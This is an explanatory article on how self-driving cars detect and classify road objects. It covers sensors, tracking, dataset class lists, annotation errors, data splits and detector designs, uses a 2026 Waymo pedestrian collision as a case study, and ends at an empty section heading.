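# Object classifiers for self-driving cars: training on labelled images and handling unfamiliar objects

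## How a self-driving car recognises what is around it

The software that steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car needs to keep track of where each thing on and near the road is, how it moves and, usually, what kind of thing it is. An object classifier identifies the kind by giving each object one name, or class, from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or animal. Developers train classifiers on large collections of images in which people, sometimes helped by software, have drawn a box round each object of interest and assigned it a class. The boxes and their classes are called annotations, or labels.

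A classifier built this way can only assign an object to a class on its list, but a car may also encounter objects that aren't on the list, such as a ladder that has fallen off a van or a skateboard rolling into the street without a rider. Engineers use the term "closed set" for the assumption that every object on the road belongs to one of the trained classes. An unfamiliar object is one that belongs to none of them (research papers also say unknown, anomalous or out-of-distribution). How much harm such an object can do depends heavily on how the rest of the car's software uses the classifier's output.

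### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the street in front of it, behind a large stopped SUV. A driverless Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked and struck her, and she reported minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the braking but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from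 Waymo.

Neither account includes the software's internal outputs, so this section describes the steps that such systems generally follow between her appearance and the braking, with details from software that other developers have published. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

The car's sensors can first detect the child when part of her emerges from behind the SUV. Cameras record colour and texture, so they are the best sensors for identifying objects, but a single ordinary camera does not measure distance, and software has to infer it from the image. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that hits a child 15 metres away returns after about 100 nanoseconds, and many thousands of pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something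 similar with radio waves and also measures an object's speed from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that motion causes. Its picture is coarse, and reflections from metal signs and guardrails sometimes produce false detections. *All You Need for Object Detection*, a survey by Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), rates the three as follows.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
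| Readings per second | 30–60 | 10–20 | 10–30 |
| Accuracy of distance | moderate | very high | high |
| Measurement of speed | none | limited | very high |
| Use for naming objects | very high | moderate | low |
| At night | poor | very good | very good |
| In rain, fog or snow | poor | poor | very good |

The lidar entry for bad weather is somewhat doubtful, because it contradicts the survey's text, which describes lidar as staying accurate in heavy rain, snow and fog. Waymo (2026) says it redesigned its newest lidar partly to penetrate bad weather, which suggests that such weather is at least a difficulty for lidar.

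Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system, with a range of up to 500 metres (the car in Santa Monica ran the fifth generation). Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. Fortune (2025) quoted a Waymo vice president who called lidar and radar "an additional safety net". The extra sensors are expensive, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the estimated hardware cost of a Waymo car at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. A car with several kinds of sensor also has to combine their readings, a process called sensor fusion. The software needs the exact position of each sensor and the exact time of each reading. Otherwise it may match lidar points from the girl to the SUV in the camera image.

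Perception identifies objects in the sensor readings. A detector is a network that both finds objects and names them. For the girl, it outputs a class, a confidence and a bounding box, which is a rectangle on the image or a cuboid in space. The confidence is the detector's score for its own answer, and it may not match how often such answers are right. Kapse points out that detectors typically pass on only the box and the class. The surrounding scene, which might include a school gate or an open car door, is lost at this point.

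A single detection has no history, so the software next links detections over time, which is tracking. Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker* documents how one open-source driving system does it. The software matches each new box to an existing track, within limits on area and distance, and then updates the track with a Kalman filter. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, describes the filter as a loop that predicts an object's next state from a model of its motion and then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. In one dimension, and much simplified:

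predicted position = last position + speed × time step

new estimate = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

The filter combines its prediction with each new measurement using a weight, K, which lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the motion model. Suppose a girl is crossing the road at 3 metres per second and readings arrive every tenth of a second. The filter predicts that she will move 0.30 metres between readings. If the lidar shows that she moved 0.40 metres and K is 0.5, the filter estimates 0.35 metres and also raises its estimate of her speed. The method looks back only one step, and Motional reports that its tracker has failed in situations such as detection errors and occlusions. A child who steps out from behind an SUV is hard for any tracker to follow because at first there is no track to continue.

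Prediction extends the track into the next few seconds. The simplest forecast for a pedestrian is that she keeps her speed and direction. More elaborate forecasts use other evidence. For example, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad built a predictor that uses where pedestrians are looking, where other people are and what the map shows, and tested it on data from drives in the Estonian city of Tartu. The planner then compares the pedestrian's likely paths with the car's own. In this case the paths cross, so the planner issues a command for hard braking, and the control system applies the brakes.

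The car has very little time to do all this. Neither account gives its braking rate, so this estimate assumes 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The distance d needed to slow from speed u to speed v at deceleration a follows from v² = u² − 2ad. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and 0.6 seconds. If the braking had begun a tenth of a second later, roughly the time one lidar scan takes, the car would have covered the first 0.76 metres of that distance at 17 mph and hit her at about 10 mph.

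Whether 17 mph was too fast on that street is a planning question that even the best classifier could not answer, because no sensor can detect a child who is fully hidden. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation within days. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), the regulator will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before it.

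### Where the name comes from

The detector learns to label a child "pedestrian" through supervised learning, which means training on examples paired with the correct labels. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each class. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the scores are meaningless.

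The training program then goes through the annotated images repeatedly. If the network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.2 when the correct score, according to the annotation, is 1, a formula turns the gap into a single number, the error. The program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The pedestrian score for the same image might then rise to 0.23. After enough rounds over enough images, the network also gives high scores to pedestrians who were not in the training images.

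Kapse describes ALVINN, a driving network from 1989 that turned a small camera image and laser range readings into a steering direction. It had about 1,200 inputs, 29 units in the middle layer and 46 outputs, which makes some 36,000 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Modern detectors have millions of weights but are still trained by adjusting them to reduce an error.

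The error measures only disagreement with the annotations, so training pulls the network towards the annotators' list and gives it no name for anything outside that list. In their survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), two engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, describe the traditional perception model as one trained for a single task, with a closed set of classes and hand-made annotations. They write that such models do well in controlled conditions but often get markedly worse on events that are rare in the training data.

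### What the class adds, and what the car has without it

An object's class helps a self-driving car predict how the object will move. A car's steering geometry prevents it from moving directly sideways, while a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. Autoware therefore uses separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects, and its limits for matching a new bounding box to an existing track also depend on the class. It runs the pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel so that a track can switch between them.

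An object's class matters more when the car predicts where the object will go. The documentation for *map_based_prediction*, a module that forecasts road users' paths from the shape of the map, lists the object's label as a required input. A package in ROS Index, a catalogue of open-source robot software, uses a different path generator for each type of object. It predicts that vehicles will follow the lane left, right or straight on, and that pedestrians will move at a constant speed, with some variation in intent. For cyclists, it combines the two approaches. The class also indicates how vulnerable a road user is, so there is good reason to plan a path that leaves more room beside a cyclist than beside a parked van.

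A car can still detect and track an object it hasn't classified. Laser pulses bounce off a ladder just as they do off a lorry, and Waymo says its radar tracks the distance, velocity and size of objects. The Autoware Foundation's published default settings turn on speed estimation for unknown objects. The description "something 1.3 metres tall, moving left at 3 metres per second, about to enter the lane" would have been enough for software to brake for the girl in Santa Monica.

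An object's position, size and motion are not enough to predict what it will do next or how harmful hitting it would be. A child standing at the kerb and a post of the same height may look similar in lidar data, but the child might step into the road. An empty cardboard box and a concrete block can produce nearly the same lidar points. The car can stop for all of these, but braking hard in traffic for every empty box is also dangerous.

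### Three failures that look alike

People often say that a self-driving car "failed to recognise" something, and the phrase covers three different problems.

A detector may miss a familiar object. For example, it may fail to detect a girl in plain view, even though "pedestrian" is one of its categories and its training images include many children.

A detector may also mislabel a familiar object. If it draws a box around a girl on foot but labels her a cyclist, the car has her position, but its software forecasts the path of a bicycle. KQED reported that before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

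The list of classes has no correct answer for the fallen ladder, so the detector may return nothing or the name of something vaguely similar. From outside, this looks the same as missing or misnaming an object that is on the list, which is probably why people confuse the problems. They need different remedies. More pictures of children half hidden behind cars should help a detector that misses such children, but no number of them will add "ladder" to the list. Ordinary tests won't reveal this problem either if annotators used the same list for the test images as for the training images. Such a test can count missed and misnamed pedestrians, but the ladder has no label, so failing to detect it doesn't lower the detector's score.

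### Separate modules and joint training

The chain from sensing to control is the textbook design, and open-source systems such as Autoware still follow it closely. Different teams can build and replace the modules separately, and after a mistake an engineer can use the record to find the module that failed. The weakness is in the connections between modules. Kapse notes that a small early error, such as a misread traffic light, can grow into a dangerous plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. For example, a simple score might count a missed pedestrian on a far pavement the same as a missed child in the lane.

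The alternative is to train everything together, from sensor readings to driving commands, so that a driving error adjusts the weights at every stage, including those that process the image. ALVINN did this on a small scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with a single network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In principle such a network needs no list of objects, but it still depends on its training examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that a network trained to imitate human drivers can struggle with rare cases because the relevant examples are sparse or missing, and they describe further training on rare and simulated situations to compensate.

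"End-to-end", the usual name for this approach, now covers quite different methods. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that have no separate perception step from those that also train the network to detect objects as a side task. Guan and colleagues argue that many influential end-to-end systems keep a good deal of internal structure. Their example is UniAD, a research system that trains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together, with planning as the final goal.

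Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model whose parts exchange learned internal signals and train together, but which also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar readings, another applies a vision-language model to unusual scenes, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks the path. This is all Waymo's own account, which gives no figures for how often the check catches a mistake.

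For judging a system, it matters more whether it outputs explicit objects than whether it is called "end-to-end". If the software outputs a box and a class for a girl in the street, an engineer can compare them with what was really there and tell whether the software missed her or misclassified her. With a network that outputs only steering and braking, the engineer has to infer what the network recognised from whether the car slowed down.

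## Choosing the classes and labelling the images

Whether a developer builds separate modules or trains one joint network, people must first choose the object classes and then label objects of those classes in recordings of real drives. Companies publish little about how they do this for their own fleets, so most of what outsiders know comes from datasets that companies have released for research, such as the Waymo Open Dataset, nuScenes and Argoverse 2.

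### Collecting drives and selecting frames

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Motional, then called nuTonomy, made the nuScenes dataset. Expert drivers took two small electric cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, through Boston and Singapore. The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from the recordings. The cameras took 12 images a second and the lidar made 20 sweeps a second, but annotators labelled only the keyframes, which were two moments a second that the team chose because the camera and lidar data lined up well. The team threw out any scene in which it couldn't match the sensors acceptably.

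The same company later used an existing detector to help choose the 93,000 single images in nuImages. About 75% were images the detector was uncertain about, with preference given to rare classes such as bicycles and to rain, snow and darkness. The team drew the other 25% evenly from the recordings so that the collection would still resemble ordinary driving. Choosing images by a detector's uncertainty is a form of active learning. It saves a lot of labelling effort on empty roads, but it may not help much with unfamiliar objects, because a detector tends to be uncertain about things that look a bit like its classes and can classify a ladder lying on the asphalt as road with high confidence.

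Some events hardly appear in the recordings. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues give near-collisions and pedestrians crossing in low light as examples. Selection methods can't supply missing events, because they only choose from recorded frames.

### Three class lists

The next step is to choose the classes, and three driving datasets differ in how many they label. Waymo's list is the shortest. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), its annotators drew boxes only around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that summarises nuScenes, lists 23 classes. Argoverse's *Overview* counts 30 for Argoverse 2, but *Argoverse 2*, the paper that introduced the dataset, counts 26, which it describes as having enough examples for training and evaluation.

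| | Waymo Open Dataset | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 1,150 of 20 seconds | 1,000 of 20 seconds | 1,000 of 15 seconds |
| Cameras | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Labelled frames | 230,000 | about 40,000 | several per second of each scene |
| 3D boxes | about 12 million | 1.4 million | about 75 per frame |
| Classes for boxes | 4 | 23 | 30 |

nuScenes contains 1.4 million camera images, but only about 240,000 of them were taken at labelled moments, six from each of about 40,000 keyframes. The data card's counts for each class add up to 1.17 million boxes, not the full 1.4 million, probably because Motional withholds the labels for the test scenes.

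Waymo also has a longer list of classes for 100,000 camera images in which its annotators labelled every pixel. Waymo's *Perception* gives 28 classes for these labels, including "ground animal", "bird", "pedestrian object" and "dynamic". The annotators separated only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists into individuals, so a network trained on these images could learn which pixels show animals, but not how to tell one animal from another beside it.

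### The skateboard, the ball and the dog

In borderline cases, it can be unclear which class name an annotator should use. The table shows the names available in each list for five such cases. The Argoverse names come from *Argoverse 2*, in the documentation for py123d, a software library for driving datasets. Where a cell holds two answers, annotators have to use their written instructions to choose between them.

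| | Waymo (boxes) | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person riding a skateboard | pedestrian or cyclist | personal mobility, a type of pedestrian | wheeled rider |
| Skateboard without a rider | no class | debris or personal mobility | wheeled device |
| Ball | no class | debris, if anything | no class |
| Dog | no class | animal | dog |
| Person pushing a bicycle | pedestrian | pedestrian, plus a bicycle without a rider | pedestrian, plus a bicycle |

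If Waymo's annotators label skateboarders as pedestrians, the network learns to do the same. The prediction software will then forecast a walker's path for someone travelling at the speed of a bicycle. Argoverse's "wheeled rider" class avoids this if there are enough examples to learn from.

The riderless skateboard is a harder case than it appears in the table, because the examples labelled "wheeled device" may not represent skateboards well, even though the name covers them. A sample of annotations in Argoverse's documentation includes a wheeled device 1.08 metres long, 0.48 metres wide and 1.22 metres tall, which is about the shape of a kick scooter. If most of the examples have handlebars, a network may learn to rely on an upright shape and miss a flat board 10 centimetres off the ground.

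None of the three lists has a class for a ball. A human driver brakes for a ball partly because a child may be running after it, but a network trained on these boxes cannot identify the ball.

A person pushing a bicycle can be labelled with one box or two. In a set of definitions from Scale AI, the firm that annotated nuScenes, a "pedestrian with object" includes someone pushing a bicycle, cart or stroller, and a single cuboid encloses both the person and the object. The definition also covers people on scooters and skateboards, although Scale AI has a separate "wheeled pedestrian" label for them. With one box, the network learns a wide shape that moves at walking pace. With two, it learns a person and a bicycle, and the tracker has to handle two overlapping objects that move together. Either can work, but mixing them within one dataset gives the network contradictory labels for similar images.

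Written definitions reduce inconsistent labelling, although they rarely cover everything. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, has a class for "portable personal mobility vehicles" and gives electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways as examples. Mopeds go with motorcycles and electric bicycles go with bicycles, but an annotator who sees a skateboard has to guess. *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases*, from the annotation-software company Segments.ai, recommends that the engineers label some samples themselves and raise a question whenever they are in doubt. This takes little effort, and it brings up cases like the skateboard before hundreds of annotators have each decided how to label them.

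### Few broad classes or many narrow ones

A longer list of classes gives the car's other systems more useful detail, such as whether a pedestrian is a child or a vehicle is an ambulance, but it leaves fewer examples of each class. nuScenes has 493,322 boxes for cars and 208,240 for adults, but only 2,066 for children, 1,072 for strollers, 787 for animals, 503 for wheelchairs, 395 for personal mobility and 49 for ambulances.

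Even these figures overstate the variety in the rare classes, because many boxes show the same object at different moments. A 20-second scene with two keyframes a second can yield 40 boxes of one vehicle, so the 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two ambulances. For Waymo, Sun and colleagues publish counts of both boxes and tracked objects. The lidar data has 67,000 cyclist boxes, but they belong to only about 620 tracked cyclists, compared with about 60,000 tracked vehicles. Special training methods, covered in the next section, can compensate for part of the imbalance, but they can't show the network ambulances that aren't in the data.

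The nuScenes detection benchmark merges some of the dataset's classes and drops others. *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists the conversions. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian", which gives that class about 220,000 boxes. Nine other classes become "void" and are dropped from the task: animals, debris, pushable and pullable objects, bicycle racks, ambulances, police vehicles, personal mobility, strollers and wheelchairs. By the data card's counts, this removes 33,778 boxes, or 2.9% of the total. This is reasonable for comparing research methods, since 49 ambulances are too few to measure much. But a developer who copies the benchmark's settings for a car gets a detector with no class for a person in a wheelchair, even though annotators had already found and boxed them.

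It is probably safer to label images with narrow classes and merge them in software when training requires it. Merging "child" into "pedestrian" takes one line of code, but separating children from a broad "pedestrian" class requires people to look at every pedestrian again.

### Why an unlabelled object becomes background

A detector examines thousands of positions in each image. During training, the program compares each position with the annotations. If the position overlaps a box closely enough, the correct answer is the class of that box. Otherwise, it is "background", meaning there is nothing to report. Annotators don't mark the background, so anything they leave without a box is treated as background.

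Suppose an unlabelled skateboard lies in the gutter and the network gives that spot a score of 0.6 for one of its classes, when the correct score according to the annotations is 0. With a common formula for the error, −ln(1 − p), a score of p = 0.6 gives an error of 0.92, while a score of 0.05 gives an error of only 0.05. The program therefore adjusts the weights to lower the score, which also lowers the scores of similar boards in other images. This makes the network less likely to respond to a skateboard than if it had never seen one. Annotators also overlook pedestrians, often small or half-hidden ones, and training then lowers the network's scores for people who look like them.

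Dataset makers can also create such gaps on purpose by limiting which objects they label. Argoverse's annotators boxed objects only within five metres of the area where a car can drive, so a child playing on a lawn six metres from the road may have no box. Motional discarded nuScenes boxes that contained no lidar or radar points. Most of those objects were probably hidden or far away, but a distant pedestrian can appear in a camera image even if no laser pulse has hit them.

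An "ignore" label is meant to prevent the damage. Waymo marks "No Label Zones", such as the far side of a highway, and flags every lidar point inside them. KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012 that researchers still use heavily, has "don't care" regions for the same purpose. A developer can then set the training program to skip the error in those areas, so that it neither rewards nor penalizes a detection there. This only works if the training code uses the marks. For example, the "void" classes of nuScenes include wheelchairs, and if a developer deletes their boxes without masking the areas, the training program treats every wheelchair as background.

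"Debris" and "other" work differently, because the network learns to report them as classes. nuScenes has 3,016 debris boxes, and py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* lists an "other" type in Waymo's separate dataset on the motion of road users. Such a class gives the planner a box to avoid, even if the name gives little information about what the object will do. But the network learns the class from examples, so if the debris in the training images is mostly branches and rubbish bags, it may not recognise a ladder as debris.

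In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of gaps in the labels. They had people annotate KITTI again and mark every visible object in its classes, which raised the number of boxes by 60%. They then scored detectors against the old and new labels using average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it gives more false alarms.

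| Detector | Old KITTI labels | New KITTI labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, trained on the old labels | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8, trained on the old labels | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on the old labels | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO, not trained on KITTI | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO, which looks for objects that match a text description, scored higher, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects that the old labels lacked. The trained detectors scored lower, partly because they had learned to detect what KITTI's annotators chose to mark, and partly because the added objects are often small and far away, which makes them hard for any detector. That difficulty alone doesn't explain why Grounding DINO moved from far behind the other three to well ahead of them.

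### How often the labels are wrong

Most dataset makers check their labels. For nuScenes, the annotation firm ran several rounds of checks that it has never documented, and Motional's team then did its own. Fong and colleagues report that staff checked the size and class of every tracked object and the position and orientation of every cuboid. They also watched videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in, which revealed several missing annotations, and inspected every object of unusual size by hand. Most published datasets document less checking than this, but these checks don't produce an error rate.

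Penquitt and colleagues (2026) did measure one, for KITTI and for Cityscapes, a collection of street images. Annotators marked every object they could find with a point, in three rounds, and those in each later round saw the points from the round before. Two people then worked on each box, and at least 11 chose its class. The percentages below are the number of errors divided by the number of original boxes. The "large and clear" columns count only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class at least 80% of the annotators agreed on.

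| | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, large and clear | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% is alarming, but it somewhat overstates KITTI's errors because it includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators left out deliberately. The 2.4% is harder to excuse because it represents 961 objects that had no box, even though they were large and clear enough for nearly everyone to agree on. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in every dataset they examined. That is true when all objects are counted, but among large, clear objects KITTI has more than twice as many misplaced boxes as missing ones. Their own KITTI annotations are also incomplete, since experts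 who checked a sample found that 11.6% of the visible objects were still missing.

An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), also found problems when it rechecked only KITTI's pedestrians, with at least 18% of the labels missing or inaccurate. The researchers asked annotators whether the object was a real human and, separately, what the person was doing, such as walking, riding or sitting, instead of asking "Is this a pedestrian?" Annotators disagreed less, although part of the improvement came from collecting twice as many answers. Questions like these would also settle how to label the skateboarder, because the software would apply one rule for combining the answers instead of each annotator applying their own.

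Some disagreement remains whatever the wording. In the 2026 study, even when experts considered a KITTI object a clear example of a class, the crowd's average probability for that class was only 0.74. A dataset that stores a single name per object loses this information, so a doubtful van counts as much in training as an obvious one. Wrong names also get into finished datasets. *AutoVDC* (2025) used a model that processes both images and text to look for bad labels, and found 39 genuine errors in its KITTI test images, including a van labelled as a car.

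Three-dimensional boxes can be misplaced when an object moves during a lidar scan. A car at 56 mph travels 2.5 metres in a single scan, so its points are recorded at different moments and positions. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in Argoverse 2 and two other datasets, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. The errors changed benchmark results by more than a new detection method typically gains over the previous best, so a developer who chooses the top-scoring detector may get the one that best reproduces the misplaced boxes.

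### Letting software draft the labels

Good labels are slow to make. In the 2025 study, drawing one box round a pedestrian took 44 seconds on average, and confirming what was in it took another 38 to 125 seconds, depending on how many people answered. At 44 seconds each, the roughly 12 million camera boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset would take 147,000 hours to draw, or about 80 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a rough guide, since professional annotators with good tools work faster on video. *STELLAR* (2026) trained detectors on an even larger dataset, with over 50 million driving examples, and gives the prohibitive cost of collecting and labelling so much data as one reason few had tried this before.

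Software now does part of the labelling. In the simplest version, an annotator draws a box in some keyframes and a program fills in the frames between, as Motional did for nuScenes. Motional also reused its finished boxes to label individual lidar points. Every point inside a car's box started out as "car", and annotators then corrected doubtful points, such as those where the wheels meet the road. Pre-labelling automates more of the work. A detector trained on earlier annotations proposes boxes and classes for new images, and people accept, move, rename or delete them and add what is missing. Sometimes people check only a sample. Waymo's website offers a set of pedestrian skeletons that software labelled without full human verification, and these labels were checked by comparing them with a small number of human-verified ones.

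A suggested label can influence the person who checks it. The 2026 study compared the classes annotators chose with and without a suggestion in view. Seeing a suggestion raised the probability that they chose that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 16.8 points on kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, but did not raise it on KITTI. People seem to accept a suggestion mainly when the object is ambiguous, which is when an independent opinion would be most useful.

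Missing boxes are probably a larger risk than wrong names. An annotator checking the draft can see a wrong name on a box, but may not notice an object that has no box. If the annotator misses it too, the next detector learns to treat it as background, and that detector then drafts the next batch of labels. A developer can measure this by having people annotate a random share of the images without seeing the draft, then comparing their labels with it.

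Software can also search for labelling errors afterwards, with mixed results. The 2026 study ran Grounding DINO over the old KITTI images and treated each detection without a matching label as a possible error. Reviewing all of these detections would catch practically every error, but fewer than 2 in 100 would be genuine errors. When the researchers ranked the detections by confidence and reviewed only those above the best cut-off, 57% were genuine errors, and the review caught 62% of all the errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse overall than this ranking. In the 2025 study, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in the pedestrian labels.

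These error rates cover only objects on the class list, so neither study counted a missing box around a ladder or a ball as an error.

### Splitting the data

Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and the test set to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new roads. The estimate is reliable only if the scenes in the test set are new to the network. Consecutive keyframes in nuScenes are half a second apart, and a car at 20 mph moves about 4.5 metres in that time. If a developer assigns frames at random, most test frames will be almost identical to a training frame, with the same parked cars and the same pedestrian slightly further on, so the network can score well by remembering the training images.

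Penquitt and colleagues (2025) split KITTI's 7,481 images at random, repeating the draw until about 80% of the pedestrians were in the training set. This method can put neighbouring frames on opposite sides of the split, which matters less for a study of bad labels than for a claim about safety.

Keeping all the images from a scene in the same set prevents near-identical images from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the sets can still overlap in other ways. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes come from 83 recorded drives, an average of about 12 scenes per drive, and two scenes from one drive may share a street, the weather and the van in front. It is safer to keep whole drives together. The test drives should also come from different places and dates than the training drives, because a street still has many of the same parked cars and roadworks the next morning.

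Waymo's split follows part of this advice. Of its 1,150 scenes, 798 are for training and 202 for validation, all from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The other 150 are test scenes from an area that Waymo held out. Sun and colleagues report a pronounced gap between the cities for detectors, so a score from familiar streets would not reliably predict performance in a new town. Only 79 of the training scenes and 23 of the validation scenes were recorded at night, and 23 scenes are a small sample for judging how well a detector works in the dark.

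## Training the network on the labelled images

Developers usually start from a published detector design and adapt it to their sensors and list of object classes. The design determines what kinds of boxes and scores the network can output, and training sets the weights that produce them.

### From an image to boxes with class scores

The first part of a detector is the backbone, which converts pixels into features. A feature is a number that is high where the image contains some pattern, such as an edge, a wheel or a pair of legs. Many backbones compute features by convolution, sliding a small grid of weights across the image, so that a leg produces the same response on the left of the image as on the right. Later layers combine simple patterns into larger ones, and their grids of features are usually coarser.

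*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector whose backbone typically shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction and represents each cell of the resulting grid with 2,048 numbers. An image of 1,600 by 900 pixels becomes a grid of about 50 by 28 cells. A distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide covers only about half the width of a cell, which probably helps explain why DETR did worse on small objects than Faster R-CNN, an older detector. Many detectors use finer grids alongside the coarse one.

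The detector then needs candidates, meaning places that might contain an object. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and its relatives, first pick out one or two thousand promising regions, then classify each one. One-stage detectors skip the first step and score a dense, fixed set of positions. RetinaNet, presented in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), places nine template boxes of different sizes and shapes at every grid position, which gives about 100,000 boxes per image. Later one-stage detectors use no templates and predict a box directly from each position.

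DETR replaced the dense grid of candidates with a small set of object queries. Each query is a list of learned numbers, which the network updates with information from the whole image through attention, giving more weight to features that match the query. The network then predicts either one box with a class or "no object" from each query.

Many recent camera-based driving detectors also use queries. *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that finds objects in three dimensions from six cameras. It uses the current images and those from eight earlier moments, about half a second apart. It spreads 900 queries over a top-down map of the area around the car. Each query carries a provisional box with a position, size, heading and velocity. The software projects points from that box into the camera images and reads the features there. For the older images, it first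 shifts the points to allow for the movement of the car and the object. Six successive layers refine the queries, then one small network outputs scores for ten classes and another outputs the final box.

PQR3D also runs this procedure on the images from a second earlier and keeps the 256 queries with the highest confidence. It moves them to where their objects should be half a second later, adds them to a fresh set of 900 and repeats this until it reaches the present. This can help with a vehicle that is hard to see now but was clearer a moment ago. In tests on nuScenes, the step raised average precision from 45.3 to 46.5. PQR3D's best published results come from a version that also uses images recorded after the moment in question, which a car would not have while driving.

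### Matching candidates to objects

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Most older detectors remove the extras with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next highest remaining box. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

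Suppose one child is walking partly behind another. Each has a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the second box is 10 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. RetinaNet deletes one of two boxes when their IoU is above 0.5, so it would output a box for only one child.

DETR learns to avoid most duplicates during training. For each training image, the program compares every prediction with every annotation and calculates a mismatch score, which is low if the prediction has the right class and a similar box. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. The correct output for any unpaired prediction is "no object". If two queries both put a box round the same girl, only one can be paired with her annotation, and the other counts as an error. Over many images, this trains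 different queries to detect different objects.

In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in their company's new version of YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors that several groups have developed. During training, YOLO26 has two sets of outputs. The first learns from up to ten matching positions per object, which gives it more examples, and the second learns from only one. Training gradually shifts weight from the first set to the second, which needs no suppression step and is used by default after training. Jocher and colleagues say that the first set is usually slightly more accurate. In driving research, *DenseBEV* (2025) still uses suppression to choose candidates for a multi-camera detector.

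Matching can fail for very small objects. YOLO detectors normally match an object to grid points inside its box. YOLO26 has 8,400 grid points for each image, which fits a 640 by 640 pixel image with three grids whose points are 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. A distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide can fall between the points of the finest grid. Her annotation then has no effect on training, and the grid points around her count as background. YOLO26 solves this by enlarging any side of a box that is shorter than the finest spacing when it looks for matching points, but it still trains the box output on her true size.

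### From scores to a weight update

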